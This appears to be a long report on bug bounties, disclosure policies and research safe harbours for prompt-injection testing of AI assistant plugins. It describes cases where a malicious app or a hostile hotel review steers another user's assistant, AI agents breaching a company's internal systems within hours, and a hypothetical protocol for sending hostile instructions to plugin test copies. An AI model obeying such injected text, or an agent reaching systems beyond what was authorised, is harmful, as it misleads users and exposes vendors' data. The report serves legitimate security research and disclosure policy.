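OpenAI's first bug bounty, launched in April 2023, covered plugins built by OpenAI and plugins researchers had created themselves. OpenAI told researchers they were not authorised to test plugins created by other people.

OpenAI added a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March 2026. It pays for reports of third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text reliably makes another user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its safety rules, are out of scope.

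The new scope includes MCP, but OpenAI requires researchers testing for MCP risks to follow the terms of any other company involved. If the imaginary travel company's terms forbid probing, a researcher who attacks its plugin breaks both those terms and OpenAI's bounty rules. If the terms don't mention testing, the researcher may be within the bounty's scope but still has no permission from the travel company. The bounty therefore works best for attacks between plugins that researchers wrote themselves, as in the ChatGPT apps experiment.

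OpenAI also pays for reports of ways to bypass its anti-automation controls, but a researcher would be rash to treat this as permission to use a bypass for thousands of plugin tests.

Anthropic limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code. It excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and invented answers, and asks people to email those. A report that Claude obeys malicious instructions in a hotel review could belong in either category, because the model produces the bad response, which is harmful because the product can act on it.

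A December 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain", and refers researchers to that party's own disclosure arrangements. The policy therefore doesn't cover a plugin that appears in Claude's directory but runs on a travel company's server. An earlier Anthropic policy has the same exclusion.

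Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It pays most for "rogue actions", in which an attack changes something in another person's account, and for theft of sensitive data. Indirect prompt injection can qualify if it has one of these effects, but Google handles jailbreaks and other problems with a model's content outside the bounty.

Microsoft's Copilot bounty has likewise excluded prompt injection that affects only the attacker. But Microsoft has also expanded its bounty to all its products and even to third-party code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Microsoft announced the change in December 2025 and limited it to critical flaws that directly affect its online services. Microsoft may therefore pay for a flaw in another company's code, but that doesn't mean the other company has agreed to tests on its servers.

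Researchers can also earn bounties from a company that doesn't own the products they test. 0DIN, owned by the browser maker Mozilla, lists models from Google, Meta, IBM and others, as well as the browser agent Claude for Chrome. But being paid by 0DIN doesn't exempt a researcher from Google's terms.

The standard legal wording has the same limit. HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other companies, has a statement protecting good-faith AI research. It applies only to the adopting company's own systems and expressly can't authorise research on third-party ones. Disclose.io's *Safe Harbor* text covers only legal claims that the adopting organisation controls.

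### Would OpenAI accept the ChatGPT apps report now?

Wang and colleagues sent OpenAI their findings on 9 March 2026, sixteen days before the company opened its Safety Bug Bounty. They reported that a malicious ChatGPT app could insert text that changed how the assistant used another app, and that two undocumented options made the attack stronger. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it out of scope, because its bug bounty at the time treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. The two undocumented options still worked in May.

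That ruling is partly defensible, because a bounty pays for reports of things a company can fix, and nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore hostile text. But the two options were ordinary software, and OpenAI could have stopped accepting them from outside apps without solving prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues think the ruling exposed a gap in the scope. OpenAI had one category for attacks that steal data and another for problems with a model's training. Their attack sent a hotel search to the wrong city without stealing data, and they blamed the platform's design rather than the model's training.

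The March scope partly fills this gap because it also accepts attacks that cause a harmful action. A new version of the report would still have to meet several conditions:

- **The product.** OpenAI lists its browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products". ChatGPT with apps arguably qualifies, since it chooses and calls tools by itself.
- **The harm.** A search in the wrong city is a weak example. The version of the attack that calls another app without any request from the user would be more persuasive if that app could make a booking or send a message.
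- **The success rate.** Wang and colleagues gave no success rates to compare with OpenAI's 50% threshold. If the runs were independent, nine successes in ten would be good evidence of a true rate above 50%, while eight would fall just short at the usual 5% significance level.

The undocumented options might also qualify under a separate clause, which says OpenAI may accept other flaws, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Removing an option is a discrete step. The shared context that makes the basic attack possible has no such fix, so OpenAI could accept the findings about the options and reject those about the basic attack.

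Google's rules suggest that a large platform can offer a broader bounty. Its October 2025 categories include hidden and persistent manipulation of the context of another user's AI product, which is close to what Wang and colleagues described. That category covers Google's products, so it wouldn't have helped them with ChatGPT.

### The price of reporting through a bounty

Bounties usually restrict publication. In its 2023 rules, OpenAI asked researchers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team authorised disclosure, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. Anthropic requires researchers in its public bounty to wait for written confirmation before they disclose anything.

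Anthropic's separate programme for flaws in its models' safeguards is stricter. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to join (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). Participants may reveal that the programme exists, but the agreement limits what else they can publish. The programme suits a consultant who wants to be paid for a jailbreak better than an academic who needs to publish a method and its results.

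Anthropic gives other companies much less time when it finds flaws in their software. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others. These deadlines don't apply to reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in Claude would probably want the same 30-day limit, though some difference may be justified because a company can judge better than an outsider when its own fix is ready.

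Confidentiality can also leave users uninformed about a flaw even after a company has paid a bounty for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies kept quiet about the flaws after paying. By contrast, three flaws in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a tool for managing code, received CVE numbers, which are public identifiers that let people look up known vulnerabilities.

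Wang and colleagues were freer to publish because OpenAI had rejected their report. With no repair to coordinate, they treated the rejection as a reason to go public. Oddly, researchers can therefore be freer to describe a weakness when the platform declines to fix it.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed how a bounty can go wrong when researchers get in through another company's software. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bounty programme. It reported that the agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages in less than 12 hours. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic used but hadn't written.

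Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. In *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the company said Cathedral first spent several days failing to breach its software directly. The researchers then reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contact details and some basic user account records. They didn't reach users' conversations, source code or model weights. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), a spokesperson said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

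The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral says it kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. An outsider can't tell who is right without a full record of what the agents did.

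Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found a serious problem. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), says he thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. It adds that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

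The suppliers were in much the same position as a plugin vendor. Nobody has named them publicly, so it is unclear whether they had agreed to any testing. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems that third parties run, but Cathedral might argue that it attacked Anthropic's own installation of the software. The reported complaint is about undisclosed activity, so it doesn't settle that question either. A plugin researcher can avoid this kind of argument by getting a written answer about outside suppliers before testing and keeping a complete log.

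### Asking the vendor

The most direct way to get permission to test a commercial plugin is to ask the vendor for written consent. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* limits the company's own research on closed-source software to products for which it has obtained appropriate authorisation. A university lab could reasonably quote this principle to a vendor that finds the request strange.

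Some vendors have already given a general invitation through a bounty, as had the vendor of the chatbot plugin that Kaya and colleagues tested. Otherwise the researcher has to negotiate. For the travel plugin, a useful agreement would identify the test accounts, the dates, the maximum number of requests and the kinds of text the researcher may send. It would also settle who sees any customer data that leaks by accident, and when the researcher may publish. A researcher can more easily agree to wait 60 days than to wait for the vendor's approval, because a vendor that dislikes the results could withhold approval forever.

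The vendor should also check its suppliers' rules on testing, because its server probably runs on rented cloud computers. Amazon, for instance, lets customers test their own set-ups on many of its services without asking first, but restricts attempts to overload them.

If the travel plugin is an MCP server, the researcher may be able to leave ChatGPT out of the test. Another program can connect to the same server and use a freely downloadable model on the researcher's own computer. The travel company alone could then authorise nearly the whole test, provided that the hostile review is stored in the company's own system under an invented hotel. This would measure the delivery rate and show whether the company's server filters suspicious text, but it wouldn't measure how often ChatGPT follows the review's instructions.

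### Access programmes and verification

OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered outside researchers free API credits. A lab could use them to test how a model responds to a poisoned tool description in a set-up it built itself. The credits help with the cost of testing, but they don't exempt anyone from the usage policies or give any rights over a vendor's server.

Verification schemes address a different obstacle. Models often refuse to help with attacks even when the system's owner has agreed to them. OpenAI launched such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Anthropic has one with three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, according to *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* by the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026). The commentator's examples of users include a consultant who carries out authorised penetration tests,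 which are close to an authorised plugin test.

A researcher verified under Anthropic's scheme could get more help from Claude with writing and varying attack texts, but would still need permission from the vendor and the platform to send them. Organisations in the scheme generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, although some customers can still use certain models without retention. A researcher who has promised to keep a vendor's flaws confidential should therefore tell the vendor about the retention before pasting server responses into Claude.

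Verified access also removes a safeguard because the model refuses less often, so after the AISI incident, a lab with this access has more reason to restrict its agents' network connections.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A few organisations that evaluate AI developers from the inside get the most access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced models. Anthropic compared the six to bank examiners who work inside a bank. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

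OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These agreements cover the developers' models and internal practices rather than their plugin catalogues. No plugin vendor has signed them, so an evaluator at OpenAI has no more right than anyone else to attack a travel company's server. An embedded evaluator might still be able to examine how a platform reviews new plugins, if the company agreed to include that. Neither Iqbal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested that process.

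Evaluators have also begun to standardise their own conduct. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and its requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 27 August 2026, for example, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be clearly undesirable, have the potential to lead to concrete harm soon, and have a specific and feasible technical fix. Transluce normally tells the developer about a vulnerability first, then waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix it. For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice.

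This distinction would probably split the ChatGPT apps report in two. The undocumented options look like a security vulnerability because OpenAI could simply remove them. The model's tendency to accept text from another app as true is closer to a behavioural flaw under Transluce's test, which is whether a problem is an unsolved scientific one that nobody can fix soon. OpenAI's March scope makes a similar distinction but would exclude this second part of the report, whereas Transluce's policy still provides for a decision about publishing it.

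Transluce may also withhold advance notice from developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. That gives developers a reason to offer legal protection, but it doesn't give researchers permission to test anyone's server.

### How older marketplaces handled consent

Software marketplaces faced the problem of testing other companies' add-ons long before AI assistants had plugins. They dealt with consent in quite different ways.

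Researchers usually don't need a vendor's permission to test a WordPress plugin. The official directory requires an open-source licence, so they can install a plugin on their own website and attack it there. The security companies Wordfence and Patchstack pay for flaws found this way and report them to the vendors. But if an AI chatbot plugin sends its messages to the vendor's server, the researcher can study the downloaded part freely but needs the vendor's permission to attack the server.

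Google Play's reward programme began in 2017 with apps from a few developers who had opted in. In August 2019 Google extended it to every app with at least 100 million installs, even if the developer had no bounty programme, and paid the rewards itself. Researchers could mostly test a copy of the app on their own phones, so the lack of an opt-in from the developer was less of a problem than it would be for a plugin on a private server.

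Google closed the programme on 31 August 2024, saying that researchers were reporting fewer flaws it could act on because Android's security had improved. An AI platform couldn't yet give the same reason, whether or not it was Google's only one, because so many plugins in Zhang and colleagues' sample passed an outsider's text to the model.

Meta left it to the researcher to obtain the app owner's consent. From 2018, Facebook paid for reports of outside apps that exposed users' access tokens, but only if the researcher had noticed the problem by passively viewing data. In October 2019 it also began to accept flaws found by active testing, if the researcher submitted proof that the app's owner had authorised it. This respects the owner's rights and gives the researcher a second source of payment, but it does nothing to get the owner to agree.

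Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira, got vendors to agree to testing. Vendors enrol their add-ons in its marketplace bug bounty, which runs on Bugcrowd, and set aside money for rewards. Atlassian made enrolment a condition of its Cloud Fortified badge, so vendors who wanted the badge to impress business customers had a reason to enrol.

This is the closest match for commercial AI plugins. Many of Atlassian's cloud add-ons also run on their vendors' servers, and when a vendor enrols, researchers get permission from the company that controls the server. But vendors who don't care about the badge can stay out, and their add-ons may be the ones that most need testing.

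## How would a research safe harbour work, and would it reach plugins?

A safe harbour is a company's promise that anyone who follows published rules may test its systems without facing a lawsuit or losing their account. Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI developers in March 2024. Their proposal has legal and technical parts because a company that gives up its right to sue can still close the account that the research depends on.

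### What the company would promise

The legal half of the safe harbour addresses the three claims a plugin tester could face and provides some help if another company sues. The technical half covers accounts.

| Risk to the researcher | What the company would promise |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | To waive its terms of use and usage policies for the limited purpose of the research |
| Unauthorised access | To treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws |
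| Circumvention | To make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act |
| A lawsuit by someone else | To take steps to make known that the research was in good faith |
| A suspended account | To make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the account, to hear appeals and to reinstate researchers it has wrongly penalised |

The promise about accounts is the weakest of the five because "reasonable efforts" leaves room for mistakes. Longpre and colleagues add two commitments to strengthen it. The company would not restrict research because it went against the company's interests, and it would run an access programme with independent and timely review of proposals.

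In return, researchers would follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. They would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies. Within those rules they could study any bad behaviour by the AI system, including outputs that the usage policy forbids. The safe harbours that developers offered in early 2024 mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, so they probably would not have protected someone who tried to make an assistant follow malicious instructions in a hotel review.

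The legal protection depends on a person's conduct, whatever their job. Longpre and colleagues took this idea from a 2022 proposal for research on social media. An amateur could claim the protection, but might have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules.

Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. In the 14 February 2025 version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide this, although it will generally presume good faith in people who follow the policy. That version also excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so it would offer little protection to someone testing prompt-mediated attacks.

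Neither half of the safe harbour protects researchers from prosecution. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and some acts are illegal whatever the motive. For example, prompting an image generator for certain kinds of picture can be a crime even if the aim is to test its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments for clear guidelines, and for legislation where researchers need a guarantee. The company's promise probably still reduces the criminal risk, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorised access if the system's owner had publicly authorised the research.

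### Who decides whether a suspension was wrong?

A researcher's account will sometimes look just like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart.

One proposal is for an outside body, such as a university, to vet researchers before they start. It would give them access through its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's user data. For AI, Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot through which AI developers already offer credits to researchers. An outside body might also reduce favouritism. The paper reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its programmes. But the scheme would achieve little if companies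 chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

The alternative combines registration with appeals:

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, institution, API key, timetable and any forbidden topics they plan to study.
2. They report flaws through the same system, so that the company can match each report to a project.
3. If the company's monitoring flags an account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend the account.
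4. If there is one, they check whether the institution is a recognised one, whether the activity fits the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
5. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and explain why to the institution or the supervisor.
6. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who works to published criteria and a deadline such as 30 days.

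This seems workable, but the fourth step favours people at recognised institutions, whereas the legal half protects anyone who behaves well. The artist whose account Midjourney kept suspending might have failed that check. Thirty days is also long for a plugin study, because the platform may change its model before the account reopens.

### From proposal to standard wording

Some developers already offered partial protection. OpenAI's covered "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. Cohere's usage policy allowed adversarial attacks on its API if people immediately reported any forbidden output. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued for a safe harbour to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but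 not AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

The next version of the plan came from a group of 34 authors, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its four main additions:

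- **A standard flaw report.** It identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies it violates. If the flaw lies in a model's output, the report should also state how often it occurs.
- **Model legal language.** Developers could adopt it to protect good-faith research.
- **Flaw bounties.** These would pay for safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws.
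- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** It would route each report to every company that the flaw affects.

The flaw report and the coordination centre matter most for plugins. Longpre and Appel observe that researchers sometimes tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. If a travel plugin passes on hostile reviews, the flaw concerns the vendor, the platform and any other assistant that connects to the same server. The report could also give the delivery and obedience rates separately, so that each company sees the rate it can act on.

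HackerOne took part in the workshop behind the 2025 paper (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). It then launched its own standard wording, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, on 20 January (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the statement promises to exempt good-faith research, "on a limited basis", from any of its terms that would interfere with it. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues, the company will say, on request, that the research was in good faith.

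HackerOne's definition of good faith resembles the Justice Department's, but it covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it would also include a test for biased hotel recommendations. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne also advises adopters not to decide alone what counts as good faith.

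HackerOne's statement covers only the legal half of the 2024 proposal. It contains no promise to keep a researcher's account open and no right of appeal. However, a company that has waived its terms would have less excuse for a ban.

It is unclear who has adopted the statement. HackerOne's announcement names no adopters. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to switch on the AI safe harbour separately. New programmes get only the older safe harbour, for security research, by default. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to Johnson's request for comment. A researcher therefore has to check each company's programme page for the badge and then read the programme's scope, because adopting the statement doesn't add any products to that scope.

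### Objections to a safe harbour

**Attackers will claim to be researchers.** This would not help them much in court, because the legal protection depends on what a person did. Someone who sold stolen data would have broken the rules, so the company could still sue. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder, because a company may have to act on suspicious activity within minutes, long before it knows whether a report will follow. A criminal with a stolen university email address could also try to register as a researcher. Registration should still help, since few attackers will want a supervisor to know about their work. Longpre and colleagues accept that the trade-off between wider access and misuse needs more empirical study.

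**Companies will be unable to cope with the reports.** This has already happened to some software projects. According to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, announced in late 2025 that it would close its bug bounty because of low-quality AI-generated reports, some of which described functions that did not exist. But a promise not to sue doesn't oblige a company to pay for reports or investigate every one. HackerOne also treats mass submissions and reports without a working demonstration as misuse, and permanently bans users for a third offence. A standard flaw report would help by requiring steps that reproduce the flaw, which are much harder to invent than the flaw itself. Small plugin vendors would still be at risk of being overwhelmed. For example, a travel company with two engineers might hear about the same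 flaw from five research groups, though a coordination centre could merge the duplicates.

**Companies can withdraw voluntary promises.** Anthropic says it may change its disclosure policy at any time, though flaws reported before a change stay under the old version. That doesn't help a researcher who has tested for weeks without reporting anything. HackerOne's guidance rules out retroactive withdrawal, and a company that has adopted the AI safe harbour can't switch it off without going through HackerOne. But the safe harbour covers only research reported "while this program is active", so a company could arguably end the protection by closing its programme. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping a dated copy of the promise and reporting each flaw as they find it. A signed contract or a statute would give them more certainty.

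**Tests may hurt live users.** This is the most serious objection for plugins, because suing a careless researcher doesn't restore a customer's deleted booking. The proposed rules forbid such harm, but well-meaning researchers can still cause it. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), from the digital rights group EFF, describes tests by large AI companies that breached outside websites, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI research, and a website of the Australian healthcare system. The companies detected most of the incidents only long afterwards. Keeping independent researchers out hasn't protected bystanders, but the incidents also suggest that a safe harbour should set conditions on researchers' methods as well as their motives. For plugins, it could allow harmless markers on live services but limit hostile instructions to test copies and the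 researcher's own apps.

### Four ways to reach the vendor

If OpenAI adopted both halves of the 2024 proposal, they would cover an experiment like that of Wang and colleagues, who attacked their own ChatGPT app with another one, but not an attack on the travel company's plugin. OpenAI can't waive the travel company's right to sue, and HackerOne's statement has the same limit. If the travel company sued, the platform could do little more than vouch for the researcher.

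GitHub's bug bounty terms go slightly further. They provide for an assurance that an affected third party will not sue, and GitHub shares a researcher's identity with a third party only if the researcher agrees in writing. These terms would help someone who accidentally finds a flaw in another company's service, but they don't give permission to look for one.

Four remedies could close the gap. The published proposals mostly concern AI developers, so how these remedies would work for plugin vendors is largely inference.

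**A marketplace clause** would require every vendor in a platform's directory to accept good-faith testing. Anthropic's directory terms already let Anthropic test vendors' software for security flaws. A few more sentences could extend that right to researchers by setting out the rules of testing, committing vendors not to sue anyone who follows them, and stating that researchers can rely on this commitment even though they did not sign the contract. The clause would cover even vendors that don't answer researchers' emails. It would not cover MCP servers or website chatbots outside the directory, and a vendor can't waive the rights of its customers or suppliers. A platform might also fear losing vendors to a rival with less strict terms.

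**Test copies** are duplicates of a plugin's service with invented customers and bookings. Vendors in Anthropic's directory already have to supply a test account with sample data, so some have part of what they would need. Researchers could send a copy real attack instructions hundreds of times without putting any customer at risk. But a vendor might protect the copy better than the live service, or let it fall out of date. Researchers could check for this by sending the same harmless canaries to both. The copy would be a poor substitute if, for example, 18 out of 20 got through on the live service but only 3 out of 20 on the copy.

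**A trusted intermediary** could keep a register of plugin vendors that consent to testing, vet researchers and route their reports. Longpre and colleagues proposed outside bodies for the vetting, and Longpre and Appel proposed a centre for routing reports. If ten labs each wanted to test the same 50 vendors, they would need 500 agreements, but only 60 if every lab and vendor signed once with the intermediary. It could also schedule the tests so that the labs didn't overload a small vendor in the same week. Vendors would still join by choice, so the least secure might stay away, and the intermediary would need funding.

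**A statutory defence** is the only one of the four that could protect researchers from prosecution and from vendors that refuse any agreement, but much depends on the drafting. Under Britain's planned reform, the defence would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers, according to the June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter by Disclose.io. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* distinguishes a helpful definition, such as Connecticut's, from a safe harbour, which would forbid developers to treat an authorised test as misuse. None of the ten bills contains a safe harbour.

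| Remedy | Vendors it reaches | Protects the researcher's account? | Protects live users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace clause | All those in the directory | Only if the platform adds its own promise | Only if the rules limit the methods |
| Test copies | Those that provide one | No | Yes |
| Trusted intermediary | Those that join | Only if the platform joins too | Partly, by vetting and scheduling tests |
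| Statutory defence | All those under that country's law | Not unless the law says so | Depends on the conditions |

A marketplace clause and test copies would work best together, because the clause gives researchers consent to test and the copies make testing safer. A platform could let each vendor choose whether researchers test its live service or a copy that passes the canary check. Vendors outside a directory could make their own safe-harbour promise. In July 2026, security bodies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance on running a disclosure programme, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that it includes safe-harbour language.

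### A protocol for 50 plugins

The following hypothetical study, with invented response rates, combines these proposals with the test methods described earlier. A university lab wants to test 50 plugins in one assistant's directory. The platform has agreed, but the lab expects many vendors to refuse. The lab keeps all 50 plugins in the study and decides how far to test each one based on its vendor's answer.

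| Stage | Plugins | Permission | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting flaws from descriptions | 50 | Ordinary access is usually enough | About $83 in all, at MCPSEC's average cost |
| Canaries on the live service | 20 | Platform and vendor | 3 entry points × 20 runs = 60 requests per vendor, or 1,200 in all |
| Hostile instructions on a test copy | 12 | Platform and vendor | 4 methods × 60 runs, plus as many control runs = 480 per vendor, or 5,760 in all |

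1. **Sample.** The lab takes the 25 most-used plugins and draws 25 at random from the rest. It fixes the methods and success criteria before contacting any vendor.

2. **Registration.** It gives the platform the details that Longpre and colleagues list, including the forbidden topics it will study, and gets approval from its ethics board. The platform's written permission names the accounts and explicitly allows automated runs. The lab uses separate accounts for the study, with the platform's agreement, so that a mistaken ban is less likely to stop its other work.

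3. **Consent.** Each vendor receives a short request that sets out the terms described earlier for a vendor agreement and asks about its suppliers' rules. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that the terms of disclosure programmes are often ambiguous, so the lab gets every answer in writing. It waits six weeks, sends one reminder and treats silence as a refusal. Twenty vendors agree, and 12 of them provide a test copy.

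4. **Prediction.** The lab analyses the descriptions of all 50 plugins and uses the results to choose entry points for the later stages.

5. **Canaries.** It plants harmless markers in listings that the vendors have created for invented hotels. If none of the 20 runs at an entry point delivers the marker, the true delivery rate could still be as high as about 14%. The lab also sends the markers to the 12 test copies, to see whether they behave like the live services.

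6. **Attacks.** A fixed program sends approved texts to the test copies and can't contact any other address. The lab records whether the assistant acted, asked the user or ignored the instruction. If a real person's data appears, the lab stops, tells the vendor the same day and deletes its copies.

7. **Reporting.** The lab reports each flaw within a few days instead of saving them all for the end. The vendor receives the delivery rate and the platform receives the obedience rate. If many plugins share a weakness that only the platform can fix, the lab sends the platform one combined report.

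8. **Publication.** The lab publishes 90 days after the last report, or somewhat later if a vendor is close to a fix. Vendors can correct factual errors in the draft but can't veto it. The paper describes the attacks in general terms and gives all three sample sizes, so nobody mistakes 12 attacked plugins for 50. It also compares the predicted flaws of the 20 plugins whose vendors agreed with those of the other 30. If the 30 look much worse, the results from the live services and test copies probably make the directory seem safer than it is.
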